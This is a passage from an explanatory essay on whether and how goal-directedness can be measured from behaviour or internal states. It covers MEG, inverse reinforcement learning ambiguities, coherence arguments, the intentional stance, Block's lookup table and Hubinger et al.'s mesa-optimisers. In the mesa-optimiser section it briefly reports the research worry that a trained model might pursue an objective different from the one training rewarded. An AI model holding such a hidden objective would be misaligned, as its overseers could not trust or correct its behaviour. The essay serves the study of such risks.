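MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. If the payoffs double, from +1 to +2 for finding the cheese and from −1 to −2 for missing it, the best β halves and the model policy stays the same. The obvious alternative, which puts the utility function into the standard formula from inverse reinforcement learning and leaves β at 1, lacks this property. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, doubling the payoffs would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018,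 making the mouse seem more directed at cheese even though its behavior is the same.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that the score lies between zero and the sum of log n_t over all the decisions. A policy that acts at random scores zero, and one that always takes a uniquely best action reaches the maximum. With one choice between two directions, the mouse can score at most log 2, or 0.69. The walker on the five-by-five grid has four actions, so over three moves it can score at most log 64, or 4.16. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. Larger tasks allow more evidence, so a raw score of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the task.

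Finally, a policy scores zero for any utility function whose value its decisions cannot affect. For example, a mouse scores zero for any goal about tomorrow's weather, however regularly it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They accept that every mouse there may score zero, but point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. This would be a serious problem if the score measured a mouse's desire, but it measures evidence. Zero is the right score because nothing that happens in this maze could reveal whether the mouse wants cheese. Zero is also right for their maze in which every route ends in a black hole, provided that the utility function depends only on where the mouse ends up.

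A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. A mouse with a blocked nose may search hard but find the cheese only half the time, and so score zero. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures do not separate goal-directedness from ability. They instead compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow.

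### Goals on the way to other goals

An agent pursuing a goal usually has to bring about other things first. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the agent scores at least as high for directedness at these intermediate steps as at the final goal if, once the intermediate variables are known, its decisions carry no further information about the final outcome. In a version of the mouse example with several moves, the final positions of the mouse and the cheese determine whether the mouse eats, so the mouse scores at least as high for those positions, under the best utility function over them, as it does for eating.

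The proof gives each intermediate state a utility equal to the expected utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so every model policy for the final goal is also a model policy for the intermediate goal.

Without the condition, the result can fail. In the original example, whether the mouse eats depends on both its own final position and where the cheese was. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 for getting it, but 0 for any utility function that depends only on its own position, because it ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time.

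MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate goals in the theorem pseudo-terminal, because behaviour alone doesn't distinguish them from goals the agent values for their own sake. If a system's decisions are linked to next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, and it is directed at a goal for next week, then it is also directed at some goal for tomorrow. Someone who suspects that a system is pursuing a distant goal can therefore look for evidence sooner.

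### A mouse that always avoids the cheese

The result about rescaling also holds for negative factors, so negating a utility function doesn't change the score either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the utility function that gives +1 for getting it. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits their aim of measuring how unlikely it is that the policy's performance was an accident. A mouse that misses the cheese a hundred times in a row isn't doing so by chance. They also offer a signed version of the score, which is negative whenever the policy does worse than random. Everitt and colleagues use a measure that is signed in this way.

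The unsigned score is better for finding out whether cheese affects where the mouse goes. The sign also makes little difference when the observer searches through many utility functions, since the search will normally include the negative of each one. But an unsigned score would mislead a company checking whether its booking agent looks for cheap flights, because an agent that reliably found the most expensive flight could score as high as one that found the cheapest. The company could avoid this mistake by checking β, which is negative exactly when the policy does worse than random.

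### How to compute the score

When there are many decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later. The algorithm works backward from the last step, using

Q_t(s, a) = E [ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ]

Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at step t, U_t is the utility received at that step, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. When β is large, the second term is close to the value of the best next action. The model policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_t(s, a)).

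To find the best β, the algorithm compares the expected utility of the real policy with that of the model. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers it if the real policy does worse. For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, a model that starts at β = 0 has an expected utility of 0, compared with the mouse's 0.6, so β rises to log 2, where the two expected utilities are equal. There are no lesser local maxima, so the method finds the best β, or approaches the right score in the limit if the policy is perfect. The method requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

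An observer often doesn't know which utility function to try. She might suspect that a recommendation system is influencing its users' preferences but not know in what direction. She can then use a neural network to represent the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β to predict the policy as well as possible. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

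### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

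One experiment used policies that usually choose the best action but choose at random with probability ε. The score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.5 at ε = 0.4, and below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 upward. The score with an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 6.2 and then to about 0.1. Both declines make sense, since a policy that acts almost at random serves no particular goal over states.

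The size of the initial drop is more surprising. A fully optimal policy scored 37.8 for the environment's reward, so choosing at random a tenth of the time removed most of the score. This is probably because these policies make random choices as often beside the cliff as far away from it, whereas the model policies make mistakes less often when they lose more utility. To match the low utility of a policy that keeps stepping onto the cliff, the model policy has to be more random everywhere. Orseau and colleagues' assumption that all mistakes are equally likely would fit these policies better.

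In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four, and they scored the optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the environment's reward | Score with an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The walker shows why the scores for the environment's reward are lower when the goal is easier. Suppose it has three moves to reach a goal two squares to the right and one up. Of the 64 sequences of three moves, three succeed. The most random policy that always succeeds gives each of them a probability of one third, so a walker that always succeeds scores log(64/3), or 3.06. Now suppose the square one to the right and two up also counts as a goal. Six sequences succeed, and the same walker scores log(64/6),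 or 2.37, because success is now weaker evidence that it was aiming for anything.

If the observer can choose the utility function, she can go back to the narrower goal, and the score returns to 3.06. The same thing happens in CliffWorld, where the optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the goal region, however large the region is. A utility function that counts only the squares in that part predicts the policy better than the real reward does.

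In the table, the score for the environment's reward declines overall as goal squares are added, but rises slightly between three squares and four. With one goal square, the score for an unknown utility function is lower than the score for the known reward, even though a flexible enough network could have represented that reward. The search evidently did not find the best utility function, which is why its results are only lower bounds.

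### Counting reward functions instead

Xu and Rivera proposed dividing a policy's probability under random reward functions by its probability under random choice. This ratio depends on how many goals the policy would serve. Their small environments allow 4^10, or 1,048,576, policies that always take the same action in the same state, so a policy that is optimal for one in a thousand random reward functions has a ratio of about 1,049.

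Xu and Rivera train their classifiers on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If a classifier gives a probability c that a policy came from solving a reward function, the ratio is c / (1 − c) by Bayes' rule. A probability of 0.9 therefore gives a ratio of 9. To favour simple goals, they also use sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few places.

The two measures can give different results. A policy that is uniquely optimal for one peculiar utility function, and optimal for hardly any others, can get the maximum MEG if the observer's search includes that function, but its ratio on Xu and Rivera's measure would be low. It is therefore harder to get a high score on their measure by making up a goal to fit the behaviour, but the measure doesn't identify which goal the policy serves.

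Xu and Rivera's classifiers may partly be detecting movement. In the small environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was, and policies that kept moving were more likely to be optimal for some reward. Xu and Rivera then tried classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. When they replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi's state unchanged with actions that changed it, the classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. When they scrambled 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same. They call the taxi results inconclusive.

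### Larger systems and other agents

CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may be intractable for much larger problems. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the causal models describe a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or is poor at following smells. The number of steps needed to solve such games can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If one mouse follows a fixed policy, an observer can treat that policy as part of the environment and still score the other mouse. Scoring is hardest when both mice keep adapting to each other.

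MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to the inside of a neural network by defining utility functions over its internal activity. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, but didn't compute MEG. They had OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated from the model's internal activity how much it valued each state, then predicted its moves with the same exponential formula. They correctly predicted 29.2 per cent of its actions on held-out states using activity from before it reasoned, and 45.2 per cent using activity from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four moves. The low accuracy might mean that the model pursues its goal loosely, but it could also come from the fitted values, which were a weighted sum of the activity and accounted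 for only one move ahead.

### Choosing what to measure

An observer who doesn't measure the relevant variable can miss a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The language model reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs but also picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves went toward the key. Someone who scored the model only on reaching the goal square would treat these moves as random errors.

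Sometimes the relevant variables include some that the agent can't affect. A robot that fetches whatever its user names may bring a cup as often as a book, so it will not seem directed at either. An observer can detect its goal only by scoring the robot on the instruction and the delivered object together.

The level of detail also affects the score, since recording four possible directions for the mouse instead of two raises its maximum from 0.69 to 1.39. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. In a maze with a single piece of cheese that always satisfies the mouse, all three goals get the same score, and the observer would have to change the maze to tell them apart. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, takes a more favourable view of this dependence, arguing that the measure at least makes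 explicit which candidate goals an interpretation is relative to.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, avoids one arbitrary choice in an earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. The earlier method looks for systems that would adapt if their environment worked differently, and it gives a yes-or-no answer. The observer must label some variables as mechanisms, and in the mouse example the method finds an agent only with those labels. MEG gives the same score with or without them. However, MEG measures prediction only in the situations the policy actually encounters, so the score can change when those situations do.

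The choice of variables matters most when they include the system's own actions. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for getting cheese, but it scores the maximum of 0.69 for a utility function that gives +1 for going left. Any policy that always responds the same way to the same situation can get the maximum score if the observer allows a utility function detailed enough to reward exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving actions out of the target variables, whereas Orseau and colleagues give complicated utility functions less weight.

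A language model's actions are the words it writes. If it always picks its most probable next word, it gets the maximum score for producing its own text, whether that text is a careful plan or nonsense. To learn anything about its goals, an observer has to score it on some effect of the text, such as whether a program it wrote runs or a reader changed their mind.

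## The objection that any behaviour fits some goal

The language model that gets the maximum score for producing its own text illustrates a general objection to the predictive view. If an observer can find a goal to fit any behaviour, she learns nothing about a particular system by finding one for it.

### Rewards that make every policy optimal

The simplest version of the objection comes from inverse reinforcement learning. If the walker on the five-by-five grid receives a reward of 0 at every step, all routes have the same return, so every policy is optimal. An observer looking for rewards that would make the walker's policy optimal will therefore find this one, whatever the policy is. Abel and colleagues trace the point to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. They add that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to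 20 degrees, and that a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The zero reward is easy to deal with because it permits every behaviour and so predicts none. For this reason, Oesterheld counts a constant utility function as no preference, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it a score of zero. The thermostat and the rock need a different answer because the goals assigned to them predict their behaviour perfectly.

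Two other ambiguities matter little. Doubling all the rewards changes neither the best policy nor the order of preference. And if the cheese always lies under a lamp, a mouse that wants cheese behaves like one that wants light, but an experimenter can tell them apart by moving the lamp. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that arises when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, and that no number of experiments is sure to remove.

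### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy π, so she has nothing left to learn by watching. She then tries to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π.

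Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Applied to the walker, their argument allows all of these descriptions:

| What the walker wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal square soon | Finds the best route |
| To stay away from the goal square | Finds the worst route for what it wants |
| Nothing | Follows the same policy whatever it wants |
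| To make exactly the moves it makes | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid making the moves it makes | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |

Reversing both parts of the description in the first row gives the anti-rational walker in the second. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. MacDermott and colleagues' score has the same symmetry, since it doesn't change when the observer negates the utility function.

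Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't rule out the odd descriptions by preferring the simplest one, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. The anti-rational pair needs only two extra minus signs. The last three rows of the table are also about as short as any description that fits. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits yields the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing the simplest pair. A short recipe then produces each of those three rows from the policy.

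This holds even for a walker whose policy is easiest to describe by its goal. The shortest program for the policy might search for a route to the goal square, in which case the reward function in the fourth row's description would contain that search. Orseau and colleagues had the same difficulty when they allowed devices that contain an interpreter for goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for human beings, the correct description is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of what these people want would have to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy doesn't determine how much of the behaviour is bias, and people's judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of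 the questions. The argument has less force for the walker, whose goal and method of planning both take few words to state.

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to act on the inferred goal. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, some reward function fits the human's behaviour and makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that she cannot get these from observation alone. Since people often agree about what others want, they must already share some of these assumptions.

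Dennett's procedure starts by assuming that the system is rational, which excludes the anti-rational walker. This exclusion doesn't affect prediction, because the rational and anti-rational descriptions predict the same moves. But someone who wants to help the walker has to know whether to move the goal square closer or further away, and she can't work that out from the success of her predictions.

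### Goals about whole histories

In a debate about advanced AI, the objection is a claim about utility functions. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, those preferences rank the gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded from related results, known as coherence arguments, that advanced AI would be goal-directed.

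Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

The construction behind the first premise is short. Let h be everything that has happened to the system so far, and a its next action. Then set

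U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

A robot that does nothing but twitch gets the maximum at every step, because its goal is to twitch exactly as it does.

When runs can end, the construction needs a small change: it must give no further points after the first departure from the policy. Suppose the walker is three squares from its goal. Without the change, going straight there earns 3 points before the run ends. If the walker first steps away, it gets 0 for that move and then 1 for each of the four moves to the goal. The detour therefore earns 4 points, and the walker's real policy is no longer the best.

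One reply is to exclude the system's own actions from its possible goals, as MacDermott and colleagues do. This rules out twitching as a goal, but a system's actions often have effects that show what it did. A mouse that always goes left ends up on the left, so it still gets the maximum score for wanting to be there. The restriction works best when the outcome also depends on things the system doesn't control, such as where the cheese is.

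The *Comment* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. As her title indicates, she thinks coherence pushes systems in this direction. She and Shah could both be right, because coherence could push systems toward goal-directed behaviour even if the mere existence of a utility function is not evidence of such behaviour.

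### An environment in which only one behaviour is best

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) state the objection most precisely in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They study as-if agency, asking when a system behaves as a rational agent would and leaving open whether a true agent needs anything more. They assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including those it never receives.

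A system can be described as a transducer, which assigns a probability to each possible output at each step. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, with its own probabilities for the next step. For example, a mouse that has just found the left passage blocked becomes a transducer that is more likely to go right. The description covers only the mouse's behaviour, not what happens inside it.

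To attribute beliefs and a goal, the observer supplies another transducer, called a teleo-environment, which receives the system's actions and returns what the system senses, along with a success signal hidden from the system. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. The teleo-environment represents the world as the system supposedly believes it to be, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. McGregor and colleagues count the attribution as permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed in that environment.

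Every behaviour passes this test because, as with the zero reward, all behaviours do equally well in an environment where success never happens. McGregor and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which a behaviour passes only if it does better than every other behaviour in some teleo-environment. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they proved that the behaviours that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which never leave an action to chance.

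The proof that every deterministic policy π qualifies uses an environment that tests whether a system follows π. At each step, the environment sends the system a random sensory signal and grants success with probability 3/4, provided that all the system's earlier actions matched π. After one deviation, success never happens again. A system that follows π misses success n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that copies π for nine actions and deviates on the tenth gets only ten chances, and it fails at all of them with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. This tiny disadvantage is enough to make π the only optimal policy.

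The random signals ensure that every situation might come up. If a situation could never come up, the system's response to it would make no difference, and several policies would tie for best. Success also has to stay uncertain, because once the system was certain to have succeeded, its later actions would make no difference.

The proof in the other direction uses an average. If a mouse tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its probability of success is halfway between that of a mouse that goes left and that of a mouse that goes right. At least one of these does as well as the coin-tosser, so tossing the coin can't be uniquely best. The walker therefore fails the stricter test during training, when it picks moves at random according to the network's scores, and passes once the engineers freeze the weights and it always takes the most probable action. Whether it passes depends on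 how it uses the scores to choose a move, and depends little on how well it pursues the goal square.

A triangle that turns right whenever it meets a wall also passes. McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour can be optimal for some task without having any special feature that an observer could detect. They doubt that anyone can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, which is what Orseau and colleagues set out to do.

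Orseau and colleagues can reply that their test also penalises long descriptions. The testing environment contains the whole policy, so describing it takes about as long as describing the policy, and the test gives the goal no advantage over a device with the same behaviour. But given the theorem, this reply depends heavily on the penalty. If the observer allows every goal and every device, both hypotheses cover all deterministic behaviours, and only the weights she gives to the descriptions can favour one over the other.

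McGregor and colleagues suspect that it would rarely help to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. They concede that their framework can't yet rank some attributions as better or more natural than others. They say it lacks a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They think the solution might be to compare a system only with others that have the same limitations.

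They illustrate such a comparison with a driver who wants to take the second exit off a motorway. The exits all look alike, and he can't remember whether he has passed any. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he turns off at the second with probability p(1 − p). His chance of success is highest, at one quarter, when p = ½. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the single best policy available to a driver with no memory. So a goal can single out a random behaviour once the observer takes the agent's poor memory into account.

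### Beliefs that depend on the goal

A system's beliefs should change as it receives new information, so McGregor and colleagues also worked out how to update an attribution. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses what the system did and sensed. In their framework, the observer must also update the system's supposed beliefs as if the system had not yet succeeded, even though it may have done so without sensing it. They call this value-laden filtering. If a behaviour was optimal for the original teleo-environment, the rest of that behaviour is optimal for the updated one.

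In their example, the system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9, which puts it in environment X. Otherwise the step fails and puts it in environment Y. The system can't sense which environment it is in, and its second step succeeds only if it takes action A in X or action B in Y. Ordinary updating leaves it 90 per cent confident that it is in X, which favours A. But in X it has already succeeded, and a second success adds nothing. Its overall probability of success is therefore 0.9 if it chooses A and 1 if it chooses B, because B also lets it succeed in Y.

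The best choice is therefore B. With value-laden filtering, the observer explains this choice by saying that the system is certain it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that she can also keep ordinary updating if she changes the goal so that the system can succeed only once. The system then believes that it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain, and chooses B in case it is in Y. This belief is accurate, unlike the strange one in the first description, but both descriptions predict the same actions from then on.

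Dennett accepted that an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together. This example shows how far a change in the attributed beliefs can be offset by a change in the attributed desires, even when the observer knows everything about the system's behaviour. The framework also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but hasn't worked out that the square of the number is 49.

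### Reading beliefs from internal states

If behaviour doesn't settle which goal a system has, an observer might look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows how the system's internal state changes with each input and which output each state produces. She assigns each internal state a belief, consisting of probabilities for some hidden fact about the world. She also supplies a reward function and a model of how the hidden fact changes. Together, these make up a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard type of problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of its environment.

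The interpretation has to meet two conditions. Whenever an input moves the system from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state must be the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule. In each state, the system's output must be the best action given the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a machine whose internal state is a single number m between 0 and 1. They interpret m as the machine's probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, which is the known solution to a problem Edward Sondik published in 1978.

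Suppose that m is 0, so that the machine is certain the variable is 2. It takes action 1, which in Sondik's problem changes the variable to 1 with probability ½. The machine then receives input 1, which has a probability of 1/5 if the variable is now 1 and 3/5 if it is still 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the variable is 1 is

(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = ¼

The machine's own update rule moves m from 0 to 0.25, as the interpretation requires.

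This method replaces Dennett's comparison of predictions with a check for consistency. The beliefs can be false, because the observer's model need not match the system's real surroundings. That makes sense for an agent that is mistaken, but it also allows many interpretations. For example, the internal states of Dennett's thermostat would be equally consistent with beliefs about a room or about a water tank.

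Trivial interpretations also remain possible. For any deterministic machine, the observer can invent a hidden variable that changes exactly as the machine's internal state does, then interpret each state as the belief that the variable has the matching value. If she also invents a reward for giving the output that goes with that value, the machine meets both conditions. Looking inside therefore rules out many particular interpretations, but every deterministic machine can still be interpreted as an agent. To exclude the trivial interpretations, the observer must again restrict which models and rewards she accepts.

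### Whether a choice of frame makes the answer arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up an observer's reference frame arbitrary. The system doesn't determine these choices, but some may still be better than others.

Some of these choices only settle what the observer is asking about. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick may use it either as part of his own body or as a separate object. An observer who draws the boundary around the person and one who includes the stick can both be right, because they are studying different systems. Adaptivity also depends on what the observer is asking about. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The walker with frozen weights adapts to a new position of the goal square, but if someone swapped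 its controls for left and right, it would keep going the wrong way. An observer can remove the ambiguity by stating what the walker adapts to.

The source of an action is harder to settle. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues' causal test gives an answer that depends on which variables the observer chooses. Where the observer draws the system's boundary can matter here as well. If a program uses a random number generator to choose its moves, an observer can place the generator inside the program or treat its numbers as inputs. If she treats them as inputs, the program is deterministic, so McGregor and colleagues' theorem guarantees a goal that singles out its behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other once the observer states where she drew the boundary.

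The choice of which goals to allow is different, because it can decide the answer in advance. If the observer allows goals that copy the system's policy, every deterministic system has one. Dennett's comparison of predictions helps most here. Suppose the observer has seen the walker in 10 of the 600 combinations of squares. A goal that copies its moves covers only those 10, so she would need 1,180 more bits to specify what it does in the other 590. If she assumes the walker's goal is to reach the goal square soon, she needs only about 390 more bits. The copied goal has the same fault as the desires Dennett invented for the lectern, since the observer has to know the behaviour before she can state the goal.

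Rajcic and Søgaard raise a problem that this comparison only partly solves. They ask how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. An observer can sometimes tell these apart by watching what the player does when she is comfortably ahead. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether an agent that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal right to it. A mouse's behaviour in a maze could not answer that, so the two versions of its goal predict equally well. They take such cases as evidence that goal-directedness is not objective. Dennett would more likely reply that no further fact about the mouse separates the two versions. The mouse's goal would then be less precise than the observer's description of it, but it would still be objectively true that cheese predicts the mouse's movements better than the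 colour of the walls does.

They think studying a system's internal activity leads to the same difficulty. A researcher can train a classifier on examples of systems that pursue goals, but has to hope that it generalises to other systems, and must still distinguish each goal from more detailed versions of it. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, instead of assuming that internal goals cause it.

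A comparison of description lengths also depends on the language used. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language where "0" stands for whichever planner and reward function she prefers. She could equally let "0" stand for the walker's table of responses, which would make the table's description shorter than any statement of the walker's goal. The lengths of a description in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but the designer can make that number as large as she likes. An observer can guard against this by choosing the language before she sees how the walker behaves.

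## The view that an agent must represent goals and plans internally

Because an observer can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour, some philosophers and AI researchers hold that a system is an agent only if something inside it represents possible outcomes and uses them to choose actions. For example, a program could store the 600 moves of the walker on the five-by-five grid in a table and look up the right one each time. It would behave exactly as the walker does in every situation they can meet, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. On the internal view, the walker could still be an agent, but the table is not.

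### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument that a system's internal workings matter is about intelligence, but it also applies to agency. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. This idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge types messages to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

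Block imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might give the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

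This machine would respond sensibly for the whole hour, but Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block called his conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

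Psychologism doesn't require every intelligent being to work like a human. Block thought that Martians with a very different psychology could be fully intelligent, and he ruled out only certain kinds of processing, such as the table's. He couldn't say exactly what the table lacks, but he called it a kind of richness and suggested that it might involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

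Block also extended the argument from conversation to action. If a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of them in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a sensible movement for each sequence. The robot would then seem to pursue goals in every situation without comparing outcomes. It would also pass Dennett's test for a true believer, because the intentional stance would predict its behavior as well as a person's.

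### Dennett's reply

Dennett granted that he would take someone for a phony if he found out that such a table controlled them. But he denied that this could happen, because the table would be larger than the visible universe and the machine would have to search it at trillions of times the speed of light. A rough calculation supports him. If the interrogator could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, the table would need 10^81 branches after 27 turns, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe (about 10^80). Dennett thought the only seriously conceivable design for open-ended conversation in real time was one that works out what the inputs mean and composes its responses as it goes. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), also argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test.

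Block can accept all this, because his claim is about what intelligence is and doesn't depend on anyone being able to build the machine. But if Dennett is right, behaviour is strong evidence about a system's internal processes, since every system that could exist and behave that well computes its responses. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block on different grounds, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

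Dennett's reply works only for tasks too large to memorise. The table of the walker's moves takes 1,200 bits, while its network has 1,764 weights, which take about 56,000 bits at 32 bits each. The network has room to store the table dozens of times over, so good behaviour on the grid is no evidence that it does more than look up moves. In contrast, one network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban can't be looking up solutions. It has 1.29 million weights and was trained on 900,000 puzzles, which leaves fewer than one and a half weights per puzzle, and it also solves puzzles that were not in its training data.

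### A definition by internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues adapted the internal view to machine learning by defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. They called a trained model that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and they worried that its objective might differ from the one that training rewarded. At the time, nobody had an example of a mesa-optimiser that acted as an agent.

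Suppose there are two versions of the walker. One calculates how far each move would leave it from the goal and picks the move with the smallest distance. The other has a unit that becomes active when the goal is to the right and directly raises the score for "right". Under this definition, only the first is an optimiser, even if the two always make the same moves. AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues thought strongly invites the intentional stance, may not be an optimiser either. It picks a move without the search that the full program runs, though its own layers could still do some search.

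### One pattern in behaviour and another inside

In *True Believers*, Dennett separated two claims that he thought people often confuse. The first is that the intentional stance describes a real pattern in behaviour. The second is that a pattern in the brain with roughly the same structure produces the one in behaviour. He held that someone can doubt the second claim without doubting the first. He was sure of the first, and thought the reasons for believing the second were good but not overwhelming.

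Dennett's main reason for taking the inner pattern seriously resembles his reply to Block. People cope with far more situations than a brain could store responses for. Language is the only known system that handles so many possibilities with limited means, because it builds endlessly many sentences from a small stock of parts. The brain might therefore represent beliefs and desires in something like a language, but Dennett noted that this argument rests on nobody having thought of a good alternative.

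One of Dennett's examples shows that a program can act as if it has a goal that it doesn't explicitly represent. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's play, since opponents could count on chasing its queen around the board. The tendency came from many routines working together, and no part of the program contained an instruction or statement to that effect.

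Dennett also thought that people usually first discover that the intentional stance works for some object, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations. Researchers have followed this order with neural networks.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

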